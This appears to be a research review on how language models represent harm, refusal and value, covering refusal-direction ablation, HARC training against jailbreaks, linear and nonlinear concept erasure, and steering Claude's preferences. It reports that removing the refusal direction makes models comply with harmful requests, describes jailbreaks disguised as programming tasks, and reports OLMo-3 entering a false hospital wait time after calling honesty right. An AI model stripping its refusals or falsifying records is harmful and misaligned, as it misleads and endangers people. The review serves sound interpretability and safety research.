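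Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, in *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, followed seven categories of harm through 39 copies of Olmo 3 saved during training. They computed a direction for each category by subtracting the average activation for ordinary instructions from the average for that category. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was furthest. The directions never merged, even in the final chat model. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) similarly describes separate probes for many kinds of harm, whose directions form a subspace with one dominant direction.

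Some of this variation may come from topic rather than harm. Violent requests and privacy violations each differ from ordinary requests in topic as well as harm, so their directions would only partly overlap even if the network represented harm identically in both. To control for topic, researchers would have to compare violent requests with harmless ones about violence, such as a question about how boxers avoid injury.

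Conversely, using the same ordinary instructions for every category makes the directions look more alike, as in the study of moral foundations. The size of the overlap is therefore hard to interpret.

The Olmo results also show how much these directions can depend on vocabulary. The directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well even near the start of training, before the model had learned much. When the researchers had the test requests reworded, the AUC for some categories in early copies of the model fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the AUC stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewording must have left other cues in place.

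Later in training, the directions also affected behaviour. Steering the chat model toward harm raised its refusal rate from 31% to nearly 100% in some cases, while steering away from harm lowered it only modestly. Some asymmetry is unavoidable because a rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Still, the small decrease suggests that the harmfulness reading is only one of several causes of refusal.

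### Moral knowledge comes before refusal

Models learn about morality mostly during pretraining, when they learn to predict ordinary text. They learn to refuse mostly in post-training, which turns them into chat assistants. Reblitz-Richardson traced both kinds of learning in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies of the model from many stages of training.

Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation for neutral text from the average for moral text in each of three collections of stories and everyday scenarios, which gave three directions that define a moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, this subspace already had a similarity of 0.869 to the moral subspace at the end of pretraining. Post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed.

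Much less of the refusal direction than of the moral subspace seems to come from pretraining. Before post-training, the difference between harmful and harmless requests gives a direction whose cosine similarity to the final refusal direction is only 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with a similarity of 0.999 for the moral subspace, but that figure compares two points within pretraining. A fairer comparison is the moral subspace's similarity before and after post-training, which is 0.757. This still supports the claim that post-training builds most of the refusal direction while keeping much of the moral subspace.

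Like the foundation probes in Reblitz-Richardson's other study, the moral subspace may capture moral subject matter rather than right and wrong.

A separate direction captures the model's moral verdicts. It is the difference between the model's activations just before it approves of something and just before it disapproves. In OLMo-3, this direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Both directions are taken from the token just before the reply, so this comparison avoids the difference in token position that complicates the Llama-2 result.

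Chance could easily explain the low similarity, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and in a space that small, about a third of random pairs of directions would be at least as close to a right angle. The result gives no sign that the directions overlap, but it doesn't show that training pushed them apart.

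Removing refusal gives more direct evidence. With the refusal direction removed, OLMo-3 stopped refusing a set of borderline and harmful requests, but its accuracy on a 48-scenario test of moral judgment hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75, a difference of one answer). So OLMo-3 could still tell right from wrong on this test after it stopped refusing these requests.

The reverse experiment suggests some connection between recognising harm and refusing. Removing the judgment direction made OLMo-3 refuse 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62, while removing any of five random directions changed none of its decisions. Moral judgment may influence refusal, or the edit may have disturbed something close to the refusal mechanism.

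### What refusal depends on

Even if refusal has its own direction, it could depend on everything the model encodes about morality, or only on a narrow signal of harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of similar requests, such as a request for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. The test copies part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measures how much the readings for refusal and moral judgment change.

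Copying everything gives the full effect. The copy can also be limited to the k directions along which moral and neutral texts differ most. The transfer is then

R(k) = (effect of copying k directions) / (effect of copying everything).

| Directions copied | Moral judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content had a larger effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, so the extra moral content seems to have added nothing. About three quarters of the information that affected refusal lay outside all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm that is mostly separate from the model's wider moral knowledge.

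The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs of requests. At 16 directions, the 95% confidence interval for refusal runs from 13% to 41%, well below the 66% for judgment. But when Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference between judgment and refusal directly, using a related measure, the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Establishing whether the difference is real would take about 140 pairs. A second set of pairs produced a similar pattern for refusal, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't measure the judgment figures again.

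The test also measures movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals. On a related set of requests with increasingly harmful aims, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% even at the most serious level. A model that refused more often could use its moral knowledge differently.

### Llama's refusals depend on more than harm

Llama-3.1-8B seems to be such a model. In the same kind of test, copying moral content produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgment. The harm direction alone accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much the same moral content as its judgments.

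Removing the refusal direction also damaged Llama's moral judgment, lowering its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, or from 36 correct answers to 29. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. The refusal and judgment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Llama, lower than in OLMo-3. This low similarity would have led a researcher to expect little damage to moral judgment, but the damage was greatest in Llama.

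Results from two other models don't show which pattern is typical. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying moral content produced 54% of the full effect on refusal, compared with 38% for harm alone, but with 19 pairs the result was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in text before it replies, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than it resembled other moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused all seven such requests. Its refusals can therefore follow from an explicit judgment of harm, even when that judgment is wrong.

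All these tests treat moral judgment as one thing, but Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads behind moral verdicts also affect other judgments. The damage to Llama might therefore extend beyond morality to judgments of manners or evidence.

### Training harm and refusal to act together

If the gap between recognising harm and refusing comes from training, more training should be able to narrow it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap this way in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

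In the original Llama model, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around the middle of the network and nearly at right angles in later layers, so their separation depends on depth as well as on the model. One kind of jailbreak left the harmfulness reading high and the refusal reading low, another did the reverse, and a third kept both low.

The researchers then read the activations while the models wrote harmful replies. For the first two kinds of jailbreak, the harmfulness reading was high during the reply, even where it had been low for the request. The models seemed to recognise the harm once they had started replying, but they kept writing.

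HARC trains a model to show both signals whenever a request is harmful. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the level that both readings should reach. If m is 0.3 and the readings are 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, all of it from the refusal reading. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any reading above zero. Similar penalties apply while the model writes its reply. Two further terms train it to refuse harmful requests in words and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

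The table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same prompts, which only teaches the model to produce refusals. The first results column shows the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, the second shows the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the third shows the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused | General ability |
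|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal only | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC made both models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A model that had just become more cautious would have refused more of both, as the models with ordinary refusal training did. On a second test of unnecessary refusals, Qwen also refused less often, but Llama's refusal rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%.

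The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from linking the two signals. Ordinary refusal training also lacked the term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, and that term alone could prevent many unnecessary refusals.

The harmfulness and refusal directions became much more aligned in the layers that HARC trained and in the layers after them. This is good evidence that their separation depends on how the model was trained, and that a model can represent harm without keeping it at right angles to refusal. Chua and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training on harmful examples was enough to break the link between the two.

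HARC training strengthens a harm signal that the model already has, so it is less effective when the model doesn't recognise the harm. One kind of jailbreak disguises requests as programming tasks, and both readings stay close to those for harmless prompts. HARC reduced this jailbreak's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen.

The penalty also treats the two readings separately, so a model could satisfy it by learning to raise each one without making refusal depend on the judgment of harm. The reply-inversion task could help show what the training changed. If steering a HARC-trained model toward harm still makes it answer "Certainly" about a cake, the model can judge a request harmful without declining to discuss it. If it apologises and declines to answer, the training may have merged the judgment with the refusal.

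## What can a linear edit remove without damaging the rest?

Unlike HARC, which changes a model's weights by training, a linear edit changes only the activations, using a fixed formula, so we can work out some of its side effects in advance. Side effects are likely when the edit targets value, because good–bad directions often overlap with directions for descriptive qualities.

### The cost of an overlap

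Let u and v be unit vectors with cosine similarity r, where u represents some part of a thing's identity and v represents its value. Ablating v turns u into u − rv, which has length √(1 − r²). If v is (1, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then r is 0.6 and ablation leaves (0, 0.8), so the identity signal is a fifth shorter and points in a different direction.

A different linear map leaves u unchanged and still deletes v. It turns any activation (x, y) into (0.75y, y), so v becomes (0, 0) and u stays at (0.6, 0.8). But the map stretches some other activations. For example, (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25.

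No map can avoid this stretching. We can write u as rv + √(1 − r²)s, where s has length 1 and is at right angles to v. A linear map that deletes v and keeps u has to produce all of u from √(1 − r²)s, so it must stretch s by 1/√(1 − r²). When r is 0.95, ablation leaves 0.31 of u's length, and a map that keeps u has to stretch s by a factor of 3.2. It also stretches any other concept or noise that lies along s. When r is 1 or −1, no linear map can keep u and delete v.

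Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove this limit and extend it to approximate edits. If a map moves u by at most δ, leaves at most ε of v, and stretches nothing by more than a factor of K, then

δ + |r|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − r²).

If u and v have an overlap of r = 0.95 and the edit may not stretch any vector (K = 1), deleting v completely moves u by at least 0.69. Overlaps between scales in token embeddings are commonly 0.1 to 0.3. At those overlaps, ablating v does little damage to u, leaving over 95% of its length.

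### Two features on one axis

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case, r = −1, in small networks that compress 16 numbers into four and reconstruct them. Each number represents a feature that is present in a tenth of the inputs. They made features A and B point in opposite directions, then tried to remove B and keep A. The table shows averages for 30 networks. LEACE is a linear erasure method, explained below.

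| Edit | AUC for detecting B | Error in reconstructing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output for B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both linear edits removed B but ruined A. A network that always outputs zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, slightly lower than the error after either edit.

Retraining the output worked because the output is nonlinear. The networks replace negative outputs with zero, so training could suppress B by pushing its score below zero without changing the activations, which still contained B. In a larger set of 100 networks, resetting one number, the constant added to B's score, raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.815.

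When training could also change how the network compresses its inputs, a linear probe's AUC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. These networks are tiny and their features are artificial, so the results show what can happen but may not hold for language models.

A developer who knows in advance which concept to remove can train the network so that the concept doesn't share an axis with others. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to reproduce colours and tied red to one dimension, using labels for fewer than 0.1% of the examples. Deleting that dimension removed both red and its opposite, cyan. When training also pushed all other colours out of the dimension, deleting it removed red and left cyan intact.

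### From repeated projection to LEACE

Removing the direction found by one probe often leaves a property readable, as it did for gender in BERT. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until the classifiers can no longer predict the property.

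Each round of deletion removes at least one more dimension, along with anything else stored there. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that deleting the difference of means once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one deletion can be enough. It proves that fitting a linear probe gives no improvement over a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation, so the average score for a class is the score of its average activation. If good and bad things have the same average activation, every linear probe gives them the same average score.

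Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, P selects the part of the whitened activation that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a property with two classes, such as good and bad, this simplifies to

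h′ = h − δ · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference of means and Σ describes how the entries of the activations vary together. LEACE uses the weights w as a linear probe to read a thing's value, then subtracts the corresponding amount of δ. In the two-dimensional example above, if the amounts of u and v are uncorrelated in the data, LEACE is exactly the map that keeps u and deletes v.

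LEACE also deletes far fewer dimensions than iterative projection. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class.

### When poisons are usually bad

LEACE removes everything that varies with value in the data, including evidence about identity. In the earlier toy network, the first entry marks kind (−1 for poisons, 1 for everything else) and the second marks value. If the two match in 90% of cases, their correlation is 0.8 and LEACE turns (kind, value) into (kind − 0.8 × value, 0).

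| Input | Share of data | Before | After LEACE | After erasing value within each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad poison | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Good, not a poison | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Good poison | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Bad, not a poison | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) |

LEACE has moved ordinary poisons almost to the same point as ordinary harmless things. A later layer that reads kind from the first entry would get −0.2 for a typical poison instead of −1. If every poison were bad and everything else good, LEACE would move all the activations to (0, 0) and erase all information about kind.

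The table also shows that the guarantee is narrow. Good and bad things both average zero after LEACE, so the predictions of a probe fitted in the usual way don't depend on the activation. But a rule that labels everything above zero as good would still be right 90% of the time. Among poisons, the good ones at −1.8 are also easy to tell from the bad ones at −0.2.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for correlated properties. An edit that equalises the overall averages for good and bad things must either remove the linear signal for kind or leave value linearly readable within at least one kind.

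Researchers measured the damage in a network that processes chest X-rays by erasing whether the patient had a chest tube and testing how well a linear probe could still detect a collapsed lung. The two are correlated, with 88% of the X-rays with a tube showing a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube information with LEACE lowered the probe's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUC fell most for typical cases, from about 0.95 to 0.61 for telling patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube from patients with neither.

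The alternative from He and colleagues removes only the differences between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis, as in the last column of the toy table. This kept the AUC for collapsed lungs at 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attack they tried detected tubes about equally well after either edit, with an AUC of 0.767 for the new method and 0.771 for LEACE. On photographs of faces, the new method helped only with strongly correlated attributes.

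Erasing value within each kind comes closer to editing evaluation separately, because it removes what distinguishes a good poison from a bad one and keeps what makes both poisons. A probe could still guess that a poison is bad, but only because most poisons are. The method needs enough exceptions to learn from. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube but no collapsed lung, and good poisons would be similarly scarce.

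### Preserving a chosen property

Another way to protect identity is to specify what the edit must keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement to LEACE. Let c_z be the covariance of the activations with the property to erase, and c_y their covariance with the property to keep. Their method, SPLICE, finds the projection P that changes the activations least while satisfying

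Pc_z = 0 and Pc_y = c_y.

In the toy network, where z is value and y is kind, c_z is (0.8, 1) and c_y is (1, 0.8). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so keeping one and deleting the other stretches some activations by a factor of about 4.6. This edit moves a typical poison to (−0.56, −0.44), where it is easier to recognise than at (−0.2, 0), where LEACE puts it. But it moves a good poison far out to (−5, −4).

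Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies while trying to preserve whether the person was a professor. When the two properties matched 90% of the time, the erasure method LEACE left only 7% of the squared length of the covariance vector between the representations and the professor label. SPLICE, another erasure method, keeps all of this covariance by design.

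They also edited the last layer of three Llama models that had to continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Some professions, like "plumber", suggest a gender only by stereotype, while others, like "waitress", do so by definition. The table shows how much a one-point increase in each kind of association with men multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no influence.

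| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

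Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE retained more of the influence of definitions. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE made the influence of definitions more than 50% stronger than it was originally, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve behaviour. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of the 7B model instead of one, the figure for definitions rose to 78.17, five times the original.

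SPLICE doesn't give a new probe more information. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same direction, a linear classifier refitted afterwards without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions with either. In the toy network, both methods keep only the quantity kind − 0.8 × value, and SPLICE stretches it and points it in a different direction. On the X-rays, He and colleagues confirmed this, finding that results for refitted linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. The choice of method matters for the model's own later layers, because their weights were trained on the original activations.

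To protect identity in general, SPLICE would need a list of everything to preserve. Each addition to the list makes it harder to remove value, and removal becomes impossible if some combination of the preserved directions equals the direction for value. That could easily happen if a network has no separate signal for value and a probe computes it from directions for snakes, puppies and sunsets.

### What survives linear erasure

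Researchers have tried to remove gender bias from word embeddings by deleting a single gender direction from words such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words most biased toward each gender and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched gender with 99.9% accuracy before the deletion and 92.5% after it. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because deleting one direction hardly changes which words are near each other. Deleting a good–bad direction would probably leave "poison" close to "venom" too.

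The deletion Gonen and Goldberg studied was an incomplete linear erasure, though their result is sometimes taken as evidence against linear erasure in general. The standard algorithm they used separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear rule could still recover gender with 92.5% accuracy. LEACE would have made the two groups' averages equal.

Even LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of what it erases. In He and colleagues' tests on faces, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure and 0.54–0.55 on new faces, but a small neural network recovered the erased attributes with an AUC of 0.86–0.90. Later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could use such traces.

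### Nonlinear erasure

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to remove nonlinear traces without damaging other information. It trains a small neural network to detect the property and calculates which change to each activation would affect the detector's output most. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, and takes a small step along that part. This restriction is meant to keep the edited activations similar to ones the model produces. MANCE repeats the process many times and trains a new detector every eight rounds.

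The researchers tested this on activations from the middle layer of 13 language models, with three properties to erase: sycophancy, gender and safety. For each, they also tracked a property that the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe still was than always guessing the most common class. The averages cover only those of the 39 settings in which accuracy on the preserved property fell by no more than the stated limit.

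| Method | Left over, 1-point limit | Settings | Left over, 3-point limit | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 15.2 | 36 | 15.6 | 37 |
| LEACE | 19.1 | 38 | 19.0 | 39 |
| MANCE | 4.5 | 37 | 2.4 | 38 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.5 | 38 | 1.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.7 | 33 | 0.1 | 37 |

MANCE++ applies LEACE, corrects the largest differences in how the two classes spread out, and then runs MANCE. When Avitan and colleagues dropped the restriction on directions, the same procedure left 9.8 points at the 3-point limit and met that limit in only 30 settings. Staying close to real activations therefore seems to protect other information.

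Correlated properties are still the hardest to separate. On photographs of faces, MANCE++ met the 3-point limit for all 40 target attributes when the preserved attributes were those least correlated with the target, but for only 34 when they were the most correlated.

These results don't rule out that a stronger probe would recover more, or that the edit damaged properties the researchers didn't test. The researchers also chose the best round for each setting using the same test data they report results on, which favours methods with many rounds. For an edit of value, preserving one label such as profession would be a much weaker requirement than preserving everything the network encodes about what a nurse is.

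### Later layers can put value back

All of these methods remove a property from the activations at the layer where they are applied, but later layers may restore it. Suppose a perfect edit leaves an ordinary poison at (−1, 0), where the first entry still encodes its kind and the second no longer encodes its value. If the next layer adds the first entry to the second, the poison moves back to (−1, −1). A model that has learned that poisons are bad could contain such a step, and an edit that preserves identity better leaves later layers more information from which to recompute the value.

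Belrose and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this but don't test it directly. When they erased part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT, its predictions changed only slightly unless the layer was one of the last few. Later layers might have recomputed it from the words, or the model might not have needed it so early.

Their remedy, concept scrubbing, applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an edit at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second layer, fit a new edit there, and so on. Fitting all the edits on the original model could leave some of the property behind, because each edit changes the activations later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder linear method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between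 entries, raised the error to 3.24, and more than half of the cruder method's increase was probably due to damage to other information.

Scrubbing value in this way would stop a linear probe from finding it at any layer. But wherever kind and value are correlated, each edit would also remove some of the information that identifies a poison as a poison.

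## Does a model still recognise things after its evaluation of them is edited?

Probes can show what information remains readable after an edit, but not whether the model still recognises poison. Studies of erasure often test only with probes. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) used LEACE to erase seven traits, such as sycophancy and optimism, from the activations of three language models. The accuracy of new probes fell from 0.893 to 0.663, while deleting a random direction left it at 0.893. But they generated no text after the erasure, so the result doesn't show whether the models became less sycophantic or stopped recognising flattery.

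### Testing evaluation and recognition together

Suppose a researcher edits a model's activations to make arsenic seem better. A proper test would take five measurements with the same edit at the same strength.

| Measurement | Example | Result if only the evaluation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice or verdict | Is arsenic in a well good or bad? | More favourable |
| Identifying and defining | What is arsenic? | Same |
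| Facts about the thing | What does arsenic do to the body? | Same |
| General ability | Exam questions on other subjects | Same |
| Evaluation of other things | Is lead in a well good or bad? | Same |

The factual questions should include facts about harm, because editing the model's evaluations is most likely to disturb those. If the model calls arsenic good because it now treats arsenic as a vitamin, the edit has caused a factual mistake rather than a new evaluation.

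Researchers need to measure a model's choices and verdicts separately because the two can differ even in an unedited model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models the same scenarios twice, once asking which option was right for a character and once putting the model in the character's place. In one scenario, a hospital earns a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, but the actual average is 38. OLMo-3-7B answered that recording the actual figure was right, then entered a false one in 20 of 32 runs. Its choice contradicted its verdict in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. A researcher who compared verdicts before an edit with choices after it could mistake this gap for an effect of the edit.

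*AntiPaSTO* (2026) includes questions about arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour, to check that an edit leaves other evaluations unchanged. Steering a model toward honesty shouldn't change its answers to these questions, so any change counts as a false positive.

Steering with random directions of the same length shows how much any change of that size would disturb the model. When Ong and colleagues did this, scores for other behaviours changed by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20–0.25 for the typical statistically significant side effect of a real steering direction. Most of those side effects therefore come from what the direction encodes rather than from the size of the change.

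The measurements also have to be combined so that success on one can't hide failure on another. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) steered three models along 1,035 contrasts, such as hardiness versus helplessness. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 average 1.33 but have a harmonic mean of 0, so a reply with a fluency rating of 0 scores 0 overall, however clearly it expresses the concept. A score for edits of value could include recognition in the same way.

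Few studies measure both evaluation and recognition after the same edit, and no published study seems to take all five measurements. An experiment on Claude, Anthropic's language model, comes closest.

### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for each of 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most, to reduce unrelated information.

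To measure Claude's preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful to unsafe. Claude chose between every two activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. The researchers converted these choices to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Admitting uncertainty scored highest at 2885, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack scored lowest at 521.

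They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and read the emotion vectors at the words describing it. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74. But the readings didn't always match the preferences. Doing boring work had a higher "blissful" reading than admitting uncertainty (0.023 against 0.004), even though Claude greatly preferred admitting uncertainty.

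In the steering experiment, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the words of one group in the middle layers, at a strength of 0.5 times the average activation length, and left the other group unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first shift and about 15% after the second.

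The researchers tested 35 emotion vectors in this way. A vector's effect on preference correlated at 0.85 with how closely its readings had tracked preference beforehand. Vectors with weak links to preference tended to have small effects, so the size of the push alone probably doesn't explain the results.

Much of the effect seems to come from valence. The more pleasant another model judged an emotion to be, the more positively its vector's readings tended to correlate with preference (r = 0.76). But low-arousal emotions also tended to go with preferred activities. The "blissful" vector is therefore not a pure good–bad direction, and adding it may change more than the model's evaluation.

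The correlations between readings and preferences were about the same across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Gilg and colleagues found a similar limit when they steered Gemma's choices with their preference vector.

### What happens to the model's understanding

An appendix to the Claude study comes closest to testing recognition directly. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe what an activity is like while they steered the middle layers, as before, on the words naming that activity. They used the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors at strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The table summarises the replies about helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. Without steering, Claude declined to give guidance on fraud.

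| Strength | Blissful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Declines and offers to discuss protection from scams | Declines |
| 0.3 | Agrees to help and calls defrauding elderly people delightful | Declines and warns that fraud is a felony |
| 0.5 | Talks about making someone's day brighter, without mentioning fraud | Insults the user, without mentioning fraud |

The other example was explaining complex scientific concepts in simple terms. At 0.1, both replies described the activity accurately, and the blissful one also praised it. At 0.3, the hostile reply still described someone explaining science, but said that doing so exposes "your own ignorance and insecurity". At 0.5, the blissful reply was still loosely about science, but the hostile one contained only insults.

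The researchers conclude that Claude still understood the activities at intermediate steering strengths but reacted to them with different emotions, and that stronger steering made it lose track of the content. The hostile reply about science at 0.3 is the best example of Claude recognising an activity while evaluating it differently. The blissful reply about fraud is less clear, because it names the crime but then describes bringing joy to hard-working seniors, which fraud doesn't do. Claude may already have been losing track of the activity, or the cheerful tone may have affected what it wrote next.

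The preference results come from steering at 0.5, the strength at which both replies about fraud went off topic. Part of the +212 and −303 shifts may therefore have occurred because the model failed to recognise what the options described, not because it evaluated them differently. If Claude registered only "something pleasant" where the prompt described fraud, it would also choose that option more often. The researchers measured preferences at other strengths, but they judged understanding from sample replies and didn't score it. A better test would pair the change in preference at 0.3 with the model's accuracy on questions such as who loses money in a fraud.

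Choosing between two options may also be easier than describing one, so Claude might still have distinguished the activities well enough to choose between them even after its descriptions had gone wrong. Factual questions with short answers would help distinguish a loss of recognition from a loss of control over the reply.

A more specific direction might avoid the problem by working at a lower strength. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector reversed Gemma's choices at strengths of 0.06 or less. The models and methods differ, so the strengths aren't directly comparable, but the preference vector would be a good candidate for the combined test.

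### What steering costs in general knowledge

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues computed "persona vectors" for character traits such as evil and sycophancy by comparing a model's replies under opposite instructions. Subtracting a trait's vector while the model ran weakened the trait, but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When they instead added the vector while training the model on data that would otherwise instil the trait, and stopped adding it afterwards, the model acquired less of the trait and kept more of its general ability. This is probably because the added vector already supplied the trait during training, so the weights didn't have to change as much to produce it.

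How much steering harms a model's general ability also depends on the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers a token only if its activation is on the wrong side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering toward compassion mostly preserved general ability, but steering toward honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points. Neutral tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method also altered text that needed no correction. Editing a model's evaluations could fail in the same way if the edit treated neutral things as bad.

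Many steering methods have similar side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of making two Gemma models express a chosen concept, including prompts and further training. The side effects they measured included changes in knowledge, mathematical ability and safety. If an activation-steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than a tailored prompt did, it also had larger side effects overall. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects.

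The table shows three of the methods on the smaller model. All the changes are on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Learned direction, strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

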